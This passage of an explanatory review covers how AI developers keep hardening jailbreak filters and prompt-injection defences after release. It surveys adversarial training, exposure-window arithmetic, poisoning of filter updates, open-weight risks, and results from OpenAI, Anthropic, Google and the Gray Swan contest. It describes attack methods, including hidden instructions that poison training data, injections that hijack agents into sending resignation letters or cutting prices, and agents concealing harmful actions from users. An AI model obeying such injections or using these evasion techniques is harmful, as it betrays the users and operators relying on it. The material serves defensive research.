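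LSA and MAGIC are two older systems in which attacker and defender developed together. In tests on their released models, the new attacker succeeded on 92% to 100% of the harmful requests, with an average of 3 to 21 queries each. Those models had trained against improving opponents, but their training had ended. DARWIN's filter will be in the same position if its developers stop after round 20. The 95.0% is mainly evidence for a better way of preparing a filter before release. The evidence for continuing to update it afterwards is that later attackers succeeded against earlier filters.

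### Is a larger collection of attacks better?

All these methods need attacks to train on, but *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that more attacks are always better. The study compared two automated prompt injection attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tried to hijack an agent on the same 560 training tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. PISmith produced the larger collection for both of the agents tested.

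They then trained each agent on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the agent learned to copy its own actions from runs without an attack. In reinforcement learning, it chose its own actions and received a reward only if it finished the user's task and ignored the injection. Two agents and two training methods gave four setups. The final test used 40 AgentDojo tasks and three new attacks, two of which revised their injections over about 250 attempts. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, and includes results for PIPETTE, He and colleagues' proposed method for collecting attacks.

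| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: injections collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Qwen3-4B: attack success after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B: attack success after supervised training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B: injections collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Llama-8B: attack success after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
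| Llama-8B: attack success after supervised training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

In three of the four setups, the agent that learned from PISmith's larger collection was easier to hijack than the one that learned from RL-Hammer's. But with only 40 tasks, one task changes the hijack rate by 2.5 percentage points. Both differences for Llama-8B are just one or two tasks, and the two collections for that agent were almost the same size. Only the difference for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning is large, at 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and even that could plausibly be chance. The test shows that a larger collection doesn't reliably give a better defence, but it is too small to show that a larger collection gives a worse one.

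He and colleagues suspect that the attackers kept repeating themselves. An automated attacker rewarded for every success has little incentive to look for another trick once one works. It may change the wording but still rely on the same idea, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already complete. Training on thousands of such injections might teach an agent to resist that idea and little else.

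To test this, they used a language model to describe the strategy behind each injection, and combined the descriptions into a short list of basic strategies. Another language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks outside the collection. For RL-Hammer, the score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, even as the collection grew. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the early stages.

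PIPETTE gives its attacker an extra reward of

1 − (how well the known strategies explain the injection),

but only when the injection works. Rewording an old trick earns almost nothing extra, while a successful new one earns a lot. The score on outside attacks rose to about 0.60 and 0.77, and agents trained on the resulting collections had the lowest attack success rate in all four setups. These collections were also the largest, so size is clearly no obstacle when the attacks are varied. The explanation is plausible, but He and colleagues haven't checked the language model's judgements against human ones, and they don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause.

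This fits with the results in *Rapid Response*, where a thousand variants of one jailbreak helped a filter recognise the same trick in other requests and in altered forms. The variants would probably help much less against a different trick, for which the developer needs an example of that trick.

A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of usefulness. Llama-8B completed 40.2% of ordinary tasks before any training, but only 15.5% after supervised training on RL-Hammer's collection. An agent that does so little gives an attacker less to hijack. PIPETTE's own training method tries to avoid this by judging each word the agent writes, as well as the final outcome. For each word, it calculates

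log [ P(word, if told to ignore the injection) / P(word, if told to obey it) ].

A positive value means the word is more typical of an agent that ignores the attack, so training makes that word more likely. With this method, Llama-8B completed 41.2% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than before.

The complete system also did well against attackers who revised their injections. On OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the success rate of the stronger of the two revising attacks fell from 92.5% of tasks before the training to 10.0% afterwards. On Qwen3.6-27B, the same attack's success rate fell from 70.0% to 5.0%, compared with 30.0% under a rival training method. However, a small model with 4 billion parameters wrote the attacks, and He and colleagues accept that a larger budget could achieve more. Only the system's designers have attacked it, so these results warrant the same caution as those for other defences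 tested that way.

Like DARWIN's filter, these agents learned everything before release, in PIPETTE's case from a single round of attacks on the original agent. He and colleagues point out that a single round can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the trained agent. They expect a second round to be harder to run, because an automated attacker learns from its successes and may have too few against a stronger agent. As the defence improves, its developers may have to rely more on stronger automated attackers, or on real attackers, to find new attacks it can learn from.

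## When does an update come too late?

A developer who updates in response to real attacks learns from attacks that have already succeeded. Peng and colleagues accept this in their rapid response method, which assumes that the developer can recognise a jailbroken answer only after the user has received it. If nobody recognises it, the developer learns nothing and the weakness remains. A critic can therefore object that updates come too late for the first victims and do nothing about the best-hidden attacks. How much this matters depends on how often an attack succeeds before the repair and how much harm each success does.

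### The exposure-window model

Suppose that a new working attacks appear each month, that each has an exposure window of w days, and that attackers use each one successfully u times a day until the developer repairs the weakness. The expected number of successes is

successes per month = a × w × u.

As an invented example, suppose that two new attacks appear each month and that each is used 50 times a day until an update blocks it. If the update takes seven days, the attacks are used 700 times a month, compared with 100 times if it takes one day.

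Halving the rate at which working attacks arrive has the same effect as halving the window, since either one cuts 700 to 350. In this model, initial strength and speed of repair can substitute for each other, so a developer can improve whichever takes fewer resources.

A faster update helps more if use of an attack grows over time. Piet and colleagues point out that people share and promote successful jailbreaks, so wide adoption comes some time after discovery. If daily uses rise steadily from zero, the total number of successes grows with the square of the window before the update. Halving the window then removes three quarters of the successes, while halving the number of attacks still removes only half. Speed matters less if attackers use a new method as heavily as they can on the first day.

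Repair times can be fairly short in practice. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an automated update system for a filter sold by Sangfor, a security company where some of them work. It adapts the filter to a new threat in 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. But each update starts only after people have confirmed the threat, so these figures probably leave out the time before anyone noticed it. If an attack goes unnoticed for six days, cutting the repair from 65 hours to 20 shortens the total time from attack to repair by only about a fifth.

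Capacity matters as well as speed. Sangfor's staff could handle only three or four new threats a month by hand, while the automated system dealt with 14 of 15 in two months without anyone taking over. If six new attacks arrive each month and the developer can fix the system against only four, 24 remain unaddressed after a year, and the delay before each fix keeps growing.

Another assumption in the model is that a repair stops an attack completely. The updated filters that Peng and colleagues tested blocked altered versions of an attack less reliably than the original. If a repair stops 90% of uses and attackers keep trying variants for another 60 days (again, invented figures), each attack succeeds 350 times before the repair and 300 times after it, for a total of 1,300 successes a month from two attacks. Shortening the window from seven days to one then cuts the total only to 700. Once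 repairs are fast enough, the developer gains more by making them more effective than by speeding them up further.

### When one success is enough

Counting successful attacks makes sense if each does little harm. A spam filter that lets through 100 messages instead of 700 prevents most of the harm. A low count is much less reassuring if a single success could be catastrophic. Suppose each successful jailbreak independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster. At 700 successes a month, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is about 57%. At 100 a month it is about 11%, which is still far too high.

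Peng and colleagues likewise think that relying on their method alone may be inadequate if one malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. It suits cases where each failure does little damage, so that the developer can repair the weakness before much harm builds up. They also expect it to work better if an attacker needs a long series of exchanges with the jailbroken model, because a repair can interrupt those exchanges.

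*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a rule for deciding whether to keep a model available. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's hypothetical developer worries about novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. It retrains its filters and model on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, so a novice might have to find a new jailbreak several times.

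The developer also keeps estimating the risk after release, and promises to reduce it within a month of noticing that it is rising towards the limit, which could mean strengthening the safeguards or restricting access. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for the time a developer would need. To make the promise meaningful, the developer has to show that the risk would stay below the limit for that month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

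A developer that needs a month to react must be able to tolerate a month with no working safeguards. Reacting faster makes this requirement easier to meet, but if even one day without safeguards would be intolerable, quick repairs can't justify releasing the system.

### Attacks that nobody notices

That month starts when the developer notices the danger. If the developer has a probability q of noticing each successful use of an attack, the chance that n uses all go unnoticed is (1 − q)^n, by the same reasoning as for repeated attempts. With q = 5%, that chance is 77% for five uses and about 0.6% for 100. Updating therefore works best against widely used attacks and worst against an attacker who saves a method for a single important request.

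Sangfor's system groups unfamiliar conversations by meaning and alerts a human reviewer only when a group reaches 30 conversations, so an attack used ten times won't trigger this alert. A lower threshold would waste reviewers' time on noise. The system also needs help with harmful content that looks ordinary. Ming and colleagues report that they learned of new categories of harm mainly from customers, such as a bank that noticed the filter had passed requests for help with gambling.

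Defenders have some reason to hope that attackers will reveal their methods anyway. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may try a jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, before anyone uses it for something dangerous. Most people who discover jailbreaks may also mean no harm, but use much the same tricks as people with harmful aims. Both are guesses about human behaviour, and Peng and colleagues call for more research on how misuse happens.

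A developer can also pay people to reveal what they know. In the safety case, the developer offers rewards for jailbreaks, searches social media, and buys jailbreaks on the black market once the price falls to what a novice might pay. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000 available. This could work well against people who sell jailbreaks, but it does nothing about someone who would rather use a method than sell it and can practise where the developer isn't watching.

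### Poisoned updates

Updating also gives attackers a new target, because anyone who can influence the training data can influence the next version of the filter. Researchers call this *poisoning*. Spam filters faced it two decades ago, because many learned from messages that users marked as spam. A spammer could fill messages with everyday words, so that the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and blocked ordinary mail. In two tests published in 2004, this lowered the share of blocked messages that were actually spam from 94% to 84% in one and from 84% to 67% in the other. But a study the following year found that retraining still stopped every attack tested, even when some of the retraining data was poisoned.

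The danger is greater when a language model writes variants of each example. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, attacked the update process that Peng and colleagues had proposed. They added hidden instructions to working jailbreaks, which made the model write the training examples the attacker wanted. The jailbreaks still produced harmful answers, so checking that they worked would not have revealed the poisoning. Eighteen poisoned jailbreaks were enough to control about 1% of the 6,000 training examples.

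That 1% was enough to make the filter block many harmless questions or miss many harmful requests. When the attackers wanted it to block harmless questions on a chosen subject, it blocked an average of 77.8% of them across five subjects, but only 4.7% of questions on other subjects. When they wanted harmful requests to get through, the filter missed up to 96% of those containing a chosen phrase. It also missed many jailbreaks of the kinds it had just trained on, if they contained the phrase.

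Such narrow damage is easy to overlook. A developer who tested the poisoned filter on a general mix of harmless questions might see only a slight rise in refusals, even if the filter made the service useless to lawyers. Testing each subject separately would help, but nobody can test every phrase an attacker might have chosen.

Huang and colleagues tried two safeguards. One was a language model that inspected each jailbreak before the variant-writing stage. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. When used to remove the hidden instructions, it often deleted the whole text or left traces of them behind. The other was to have MetaSecAlign, the model trained to resist prompt injection, write the variants. In a test on questions about law, this cut the share of harmless ones blocked from 98% to zero. However, the hidden instructions were fixed templates,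 and MetaSecAlign did badly against the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a rapid response system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoned data all at once. Their experiments support the weaker claim that the standard design doesn't resist poisoned data. The MetaSecAlign result suggests that a better design could do all three against simple attackers, but nobody has shown whether it could against determined ones.

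Attackers can also use false reports to corrupt an update. *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested language models that moderate online posts, and let them reconsider after reading an objection that seemed to come from a human annotator. False objections lowered accuracy by 26.49% on average for two fairly small models, while correct ones raised it by 14.77%. The models were not retrained in these tests, but a developer who used one to confirm user reports could end up training on whatever the most persuasive reporters claimed.

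Ratings can do similar damage to the language model itself. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user with no special access got a model to produce false statements some of the time and rated those answers highly. After training on the ratings, the model repeated the false claims in other contexts. The same approach made it write insecure code and believable but false financial news. General test scores hardly changed, so they would not have revealed the problem. The poisoned examples made up 10% of a training set of only 2,000 examples, a much larger share than one user would normally have in a big service. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. If so, a larger training set would protect the developer less than one might expect.

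A filter that learns from its own labels, like the one Piet and colleagues retrained every week, can go wrong even without false reports. If the filter wrongly passed a jailbreak, an attacker could send many copies of it, and the filter would then train on them as harmless.

Even an update that changes only the filter's threshold can be attacked. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied simple detectors that read a language model's internal activity. The operator keeps 1,000 harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that the detector flags the ten with the highest scores, a false positive rate of 1%. If an attacker slips ten very suspicious prompts into this collection, those ten account for all the permitted false positives, and the threshold is set far too high. In the tests, the detector then flagged at most 1.7% of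 harmful prompts. The attacker must be able to alter the stored collection, so the risk comes mainly from suppliers and insiders.

The best general safeguard is to keep a set of correctly labelled prompts that attackers can't influence, and to test every update on them before release. Shire and Kim also simulated an attacker who controlled an update to the underlying language model. In three of five runs, the attacker reduced detection of one category of harm without triggering either of two checks that needed no new labels. A test on labelled harmful prompts from every targeted category caught all three cases, although Shire and Kim designed it after seeing the results. A developer can also limit how many training examples come from one account, and keep the previous filter ready in case the new one performs badly. These precautions take time, which lengthens the exposure window.

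### Models that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the developer controls the running system, which it doesn't when the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025, outsiders found that an updated version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. The problem was a fault in the model rather than an attack, but OpenAI could respond to an attack in the same way. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because existing copies would still work even if OpenAI stopped distributing the model.

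In the model above, the exposure window for those copies may never close. The developer can't monitor them for new attacks, and users can switch off a separate filter. Users can also remove protections inside the model by training it further, and Casper and colleagues think that enough training can undo any safeguard. At most, developers can hope to make this take a lot of resources.

The harm can spread to models that the developer does control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers can use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, out of reach of the closed model's monitoring. The report adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. An improved version can still protect people who choose to install it, and a company that offers the model online can install it for all its customers. But these updates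 don't help against someone who keeps using the old version because it is easier to misuse.

Developers of open-weight models therefore have to rely mostly on one-time defences. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for an attacker to unlock. Casper and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological weapons risks, but one attempt at filtering on gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers can also release a model in stages, first as a monitored service and later by publishing the parameters. This lets them find and repair some weaknesses while they still control every copy. They can no longer update every copy after publication, so attacks that appear after that point matter most.

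### Measuring a defence over time

A single attack success rate doesn't show whether updates arrive in time. Two filters might both stop 99% of known attacks at the end of a month, even if one developer took a day to repair each weakness and the other took three weeks. Dai and colleagues' resilience requirements limit both recovery time and the error rate at each moment. But a defence can meet them and still allow a great deal of harm if new attacks arrive often enough, so a test also has to measure the total harm.

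The table compares three invented services. A tester launches five new attacks against each on the first day of a 30-day test, and each attack succeeds 50 times a day until the service repairs the weakness. Each service also receives a million harmless inputs.

| | Service A | Service B | Service C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks noticed and repaired | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Average repair delay for those attacks | 4 days | 1 day | 1 day |
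| Successful uses over the month | 1,000 | 3,150 | 250 |
| Harmless inputs blocked | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

Service B repairs weaknesses four times as fast as Service A but allows three times as many successes, because two attacks went unnoticed all month. Leaving such attacks out of the average delay makes a service that fails to look for them seem faster. An independent tester can avoid this by counting unrepaired attacks as lasting until the end of the test. A company that reports on its own live service can't count the attacks it missed, so its figures for both delay and harm will tend to be too low.

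Service C has the fewest successful attacks, but it blocks 40 times as many harmless inputs as the others. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack can do. It would be a bad trade-off for a spam filter, but might be a good one for a model that could help someone make a weapon. A test should therefore weight successful attacks by the harm they cause, if anyone can estimate it.

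The tester also has to keep measuring harmless inputs, because an update elsewhere in the system can change how many of them the filter blocks. Shire and Kim kept their detectors and thresholds fixed while replacing the underlying language models with newer versions. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. An operator who relied on a standard measure of how well a detector ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones would have missed the problem, because that measure barely changed.

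## What do AI developers do in practice, and what do their results show?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep working on their defences after release. Most published figures on how well this works come from the companies themselves, which choose the test, the attacker and the numbers to report. Public contests provide some outside evidence, although the same companies often sponsor them.

### OpenAI's automated attacker for Atlas

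Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, ChatGPT looks at pages, clicks and types for the user, sometimes on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for prompt injections that work on this agent:

1. A language model trained as an attacker writes a possible injection.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
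3. The attacker revises the injection in light of the record, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the attacker for injections that work, so it gets better at writing them.
5. OpenAI retrains the agent, giving priority to the attacks it currently fails to resist, and releases the new version.

One injection found this way was an email planted in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI says the attacker also found methods that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users.

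In the rapid response method of Peng and colleagues, the developer waits for someone else to attack. OpenAI tries to find the attack first, and when it succeeds there is no exposure window. OpenAI's own attacker can also read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. But OpenAI has to find every important weakness, because an outsider needs only one that it missed.

The December account gives no attack success rates, so readers can't tell how much the update helped. OpenAI expects the cycle to continue, writing that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out where possible, check its requests for confirmation and avoid giving it broad instructions. These measures help contain attacks, but much of that containment depends on the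 user's diligence.

Some security specialists doubt that this is enough. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that red-teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He wants much clearer limits on what such systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI and Eriksen agree that prompt injection will last, but disagree about whether a browser agent is worth the risk for ordinary users in the meantime.

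### GPT-Red

By July 2026 OpenAI had a stronger attacker, described in *GPT‑Red* (2026). GPT-Red is a language model that learned to attack by playing against a varied group of defending models. It earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. The training took about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest runs for refining a model after its initial training.

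OpenAI used a copy of a public prompt injection contest to compare GPT-Red with people. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original, the Gray Swan contest, which had 464 participants. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. The scenarios were different from those GPT-Red was trained on.

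This is OpenAI's own result, and because a program can make far more attempts than a person, it doesn't show that GPT-Red is better at devising attacks for the same effort. The human figure may also be low if it comes from the original contest, because GPT-5.1 was added late and received fewer attempts than any other model.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside a test environment, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the agent, then got the real one to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation was a close copy, and OpenAI described the system to GPT-Red, so most outside attackers would start with less information.

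OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It reports large gains:

- One class of attack, which presents the model with fake reasoning as if it were the model's own, had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. It succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.
- On OpenAI's hardest test of what it calls direct prompt injection, the new model failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.
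- GPT-Red's own direct injections succeeded only 0.05% of the time.
- On several tests of injections hidden in web pages and developer tools, the new model behaved correctly more than 97% of the time.

OpenAI also tested whether the model had become less capable or refused more legitimate requests, and reports that it had not.

The 0.05% is the least informative of these figures, because GPT-5.6 Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. DARWIN's filters likewise did well against earlier versions of their attacker and much worse against later ones. OpenAI reports that training its attacker further has already produced new attacks that break existing models. Schneier quotes far higher success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but a rate measured against a developer's own attacker is a poor guide to what other attackers can achieve.

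OpenAI uses other defences in addition to training. For dangerous cybersecurity requests, it may block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model or refer the case for enforcement, which combines automated and human review. It also works with outside teams that try to get past the combined defences.

### How Anthropic turns rules into a filter

Anthropic has published most about jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained using a written list of rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. The rules name categories of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, they permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

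The rules become a filter in five steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, both permitted and forbidden, and then writes answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and paraphrase these texts, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks invents further attacks.
4. Anthropic adds a large collection of harmless requests and answers, so that the filter doesn't learn to block ordinary chemistry.
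5. It trains two filters on the results. One reads the user's request. The other reads the model's answer as it appears and stops it partway through if the text starts to look harmful.

Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the rules and generating new training data. It doesn't have to wait for examples from real attackers, although it can add them.

Sharma and colleagues measured the filters against *universal* jailbreaks, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a subject. They argue that a novice trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers and couldn't tell which were wrong. This choice disappointed Willison, who thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. The universal standard fits Anthropic's concern about novices better than it fits the threat from experts,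 because someone who already knows most of a process may need only one missing answer.

In the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's blog post about the work, reports 183 active participants. By Anthropic's estimate, they spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, and nobody got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. One reported attack seemed to succeed, but the cause was a programming error that would have affected even a perfect filter, because it let a little more text through after the filter had signalled the system to stop.

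The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a cheaper and more lenient version. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. In a sample of 5,000 conversations with real users, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which could be due to chance. Protection raised running costs by 23.7%.

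### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a model protected by filters to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic did not change the filters during that week, so the challenge tested a fixed defence against adaptive attackers. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's jailbreak to be borderline universal. The successful methods included codes, role-play and harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and people had used most of these on earlier models.

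The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also points out that on a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the filters and then repaired the weakness. This is plausible, but the challenge didn't test it. Without repair, the filters lasted less than a week against a few hundred motivated people.

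### The 2026 successor

In further testing, Anthropic found two gaps in the design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking text and have the model reassemble it. An attacker could also have the model disguise its answer, so that the output filter, which checked the answer without the request, classified it as harmless. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an *exchange classifier*, which assesses the answer together with the request.

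This worked better but cost half as much again to run, so they made it cheaper. In the final system, a *probe* first checks every conversation. The probe is a simple calculation on the internal activity that the language model produces anyway, so it costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5% of conversations to a second filter, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × second filter's score.

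The combination helps because the probe and the second filter tend to make different mistakes. The first stage can also flag many harmless conversations without annoying users, because it only passes them to the second.

The table compares the four designs that Anthropic's red-teamers attacked. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the forbidden questions, of which there were usually eight.

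| Design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming queries | Running cost (older design = 100) | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, two separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic says the final system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

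The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the older design is much weaker. The final system had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries, compared with the between three and four expected at the older design's rate. If the two designs were equally strong, a gap at least this large in the new one's favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The designs also guarded different language models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards for some of the tests.

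Anthropic says the refusal rate fell 87% from the original system, from the 0.38% reported in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the older design in the table, the rate fell by about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer requests than the final one. All the rates are low. At 0.05%, a service that receives a million requests a day would refuse 500, some of them real attacks.

### Google's tests of Gemini

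Google's main public account of its defences concerns prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously runs a set of adaptive attacks against successive versions of its Gemini models. Gemini can call tools that read a user's data, and some of those tools also bring in text from strangers.

Google found, as the academic tests did, that defences that hold against static attacks are weaker against adaptive ones. In outside tests that year, the search program of Nasr and colleagues easily hijacked an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the same model came last in the Gray Swan contest.

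### Tests by outsiders

The Gray Swan contest gives detailed results for 13 models, although it is only partly independent. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it and helped design the scenarios, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. Participants saw the models only under random false names, which made it harder to favour one company's model.

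In each scenario, an attacker had to make an agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of about 12,000 attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of about 19,600). But attackers succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios against Claude Opus 4.5, and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

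The rates also leave out attacks that worked but were visible to the user. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. The 16% figure is therefore the relevant one for an operator who cares about the action itself.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation so far and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks like these, in which the agent reads the planted text and acts once. An attacker who could respond to the agent over several turns might do better.

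For every model, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the models had only a few weaknesses and participants had been using them up, the curves would have flattened, as the discovery of old flaws in OpenBSD eventually did. But nobody repaired the models during the contest, and participants could reuse a successful trick in a new scenario. The steady rise shows that an unchanged model doesn't become safer merely because people have already attacked it, but it provides little evidence about what repairs would achieve.

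More capable models were not reliably harder to hijack. Attack success correlated only weakly with scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and the correlation could have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that the developer's training methods matter more, and they report that an earlier Gray Swan contest suggested the same. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes that contest, which also paid people for successful attacks on agents, such as getting an assistant to reveal another patient's medical records.

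Developers replace their models every few months, so contest results soon become outdated. Gray Swan therefore repeats its contest with new scenarios. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also announces a three-week contest, sponsored by Reflection and other developers, on agents as companies sell them. The earlier rounds instead tested models in simulated settings, without the filters and permissions of a commercial product.

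System cards give results for newer models, but the results are hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was far easier to hijack through a graphical interface than in a restricted coding environment, so a developer can make a model look strong or weak by choosing where to test it. Two companies' percentages are comparable only if their tests used similar settings, attackers and numbers of attempts.

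### How common are attacks in the wild?

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, to find out how many attacks appear on ordinary websites, outside contests that pay people to attempt them. It looked for typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, then used Gemini to judge the purpose of each passage and had people check those that remained. It published the results in April 2026.

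Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The real injections were mainly of these kinds:

- pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone
- requests to add useful context to a summary
- attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business
- attempts to keep AI agents away, including a page that never finishes loading
- attempts to steal data or delete files.

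Google found only a small number of attempts to steal data, and those were crude. Some looked like experiments by the website's owner. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. The injections that tried to delete files could do great damage if an agent followed them, but Google thought they were unlikely to work.

Google reports that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute numbers, so the rise is hard to interpret. It could easily be chance if the count went from 25 pages to 33, but not if it went from 2,500 to 3,300. The number would triple in a year at the same pace, but three months is too short to establish a trend.

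The search was also limited mostly to static websites. It left out most social media, anything behind a login, and private email, where an attacker could target one company's agent. It relied on familiar phrases, so it was most likely to find attacks by the least skilful attackers. The method therefore partly explains the finding that attacks were unsophisticated, but a search of this size should have found the published advanced attacks if people were copying them widely.

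Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published real examples of these injections in the same week as Google. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how common such injections are and what their writers want. They point out that both a site's owner and its contributors can plant instructions, so a reader can't judge a page by who runs the site.

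These searches all count attempted attacks. Operators need to know how many succeed, but neither OpenAI's account of Atlas nor Anthropic's accounts of its filters give that number for live users. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more skilled, because hijacking an agent is more useful now that agents can do more, and because attackers can use AI to automate their own work. Google sells security products and so has a commercial interest in this forecast, but its reasoning is sound.

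### Have attacks become costlier, or only different?

There is too little data from before 2025 to show that attacks have become rarer, but there is better evidence that some now take more effort. Red-teamers found four jailbreaks that worked on every question against Anthropic's older design, and reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The single high-risk jailbreak against the final system took 30 hours and did not work on every question.

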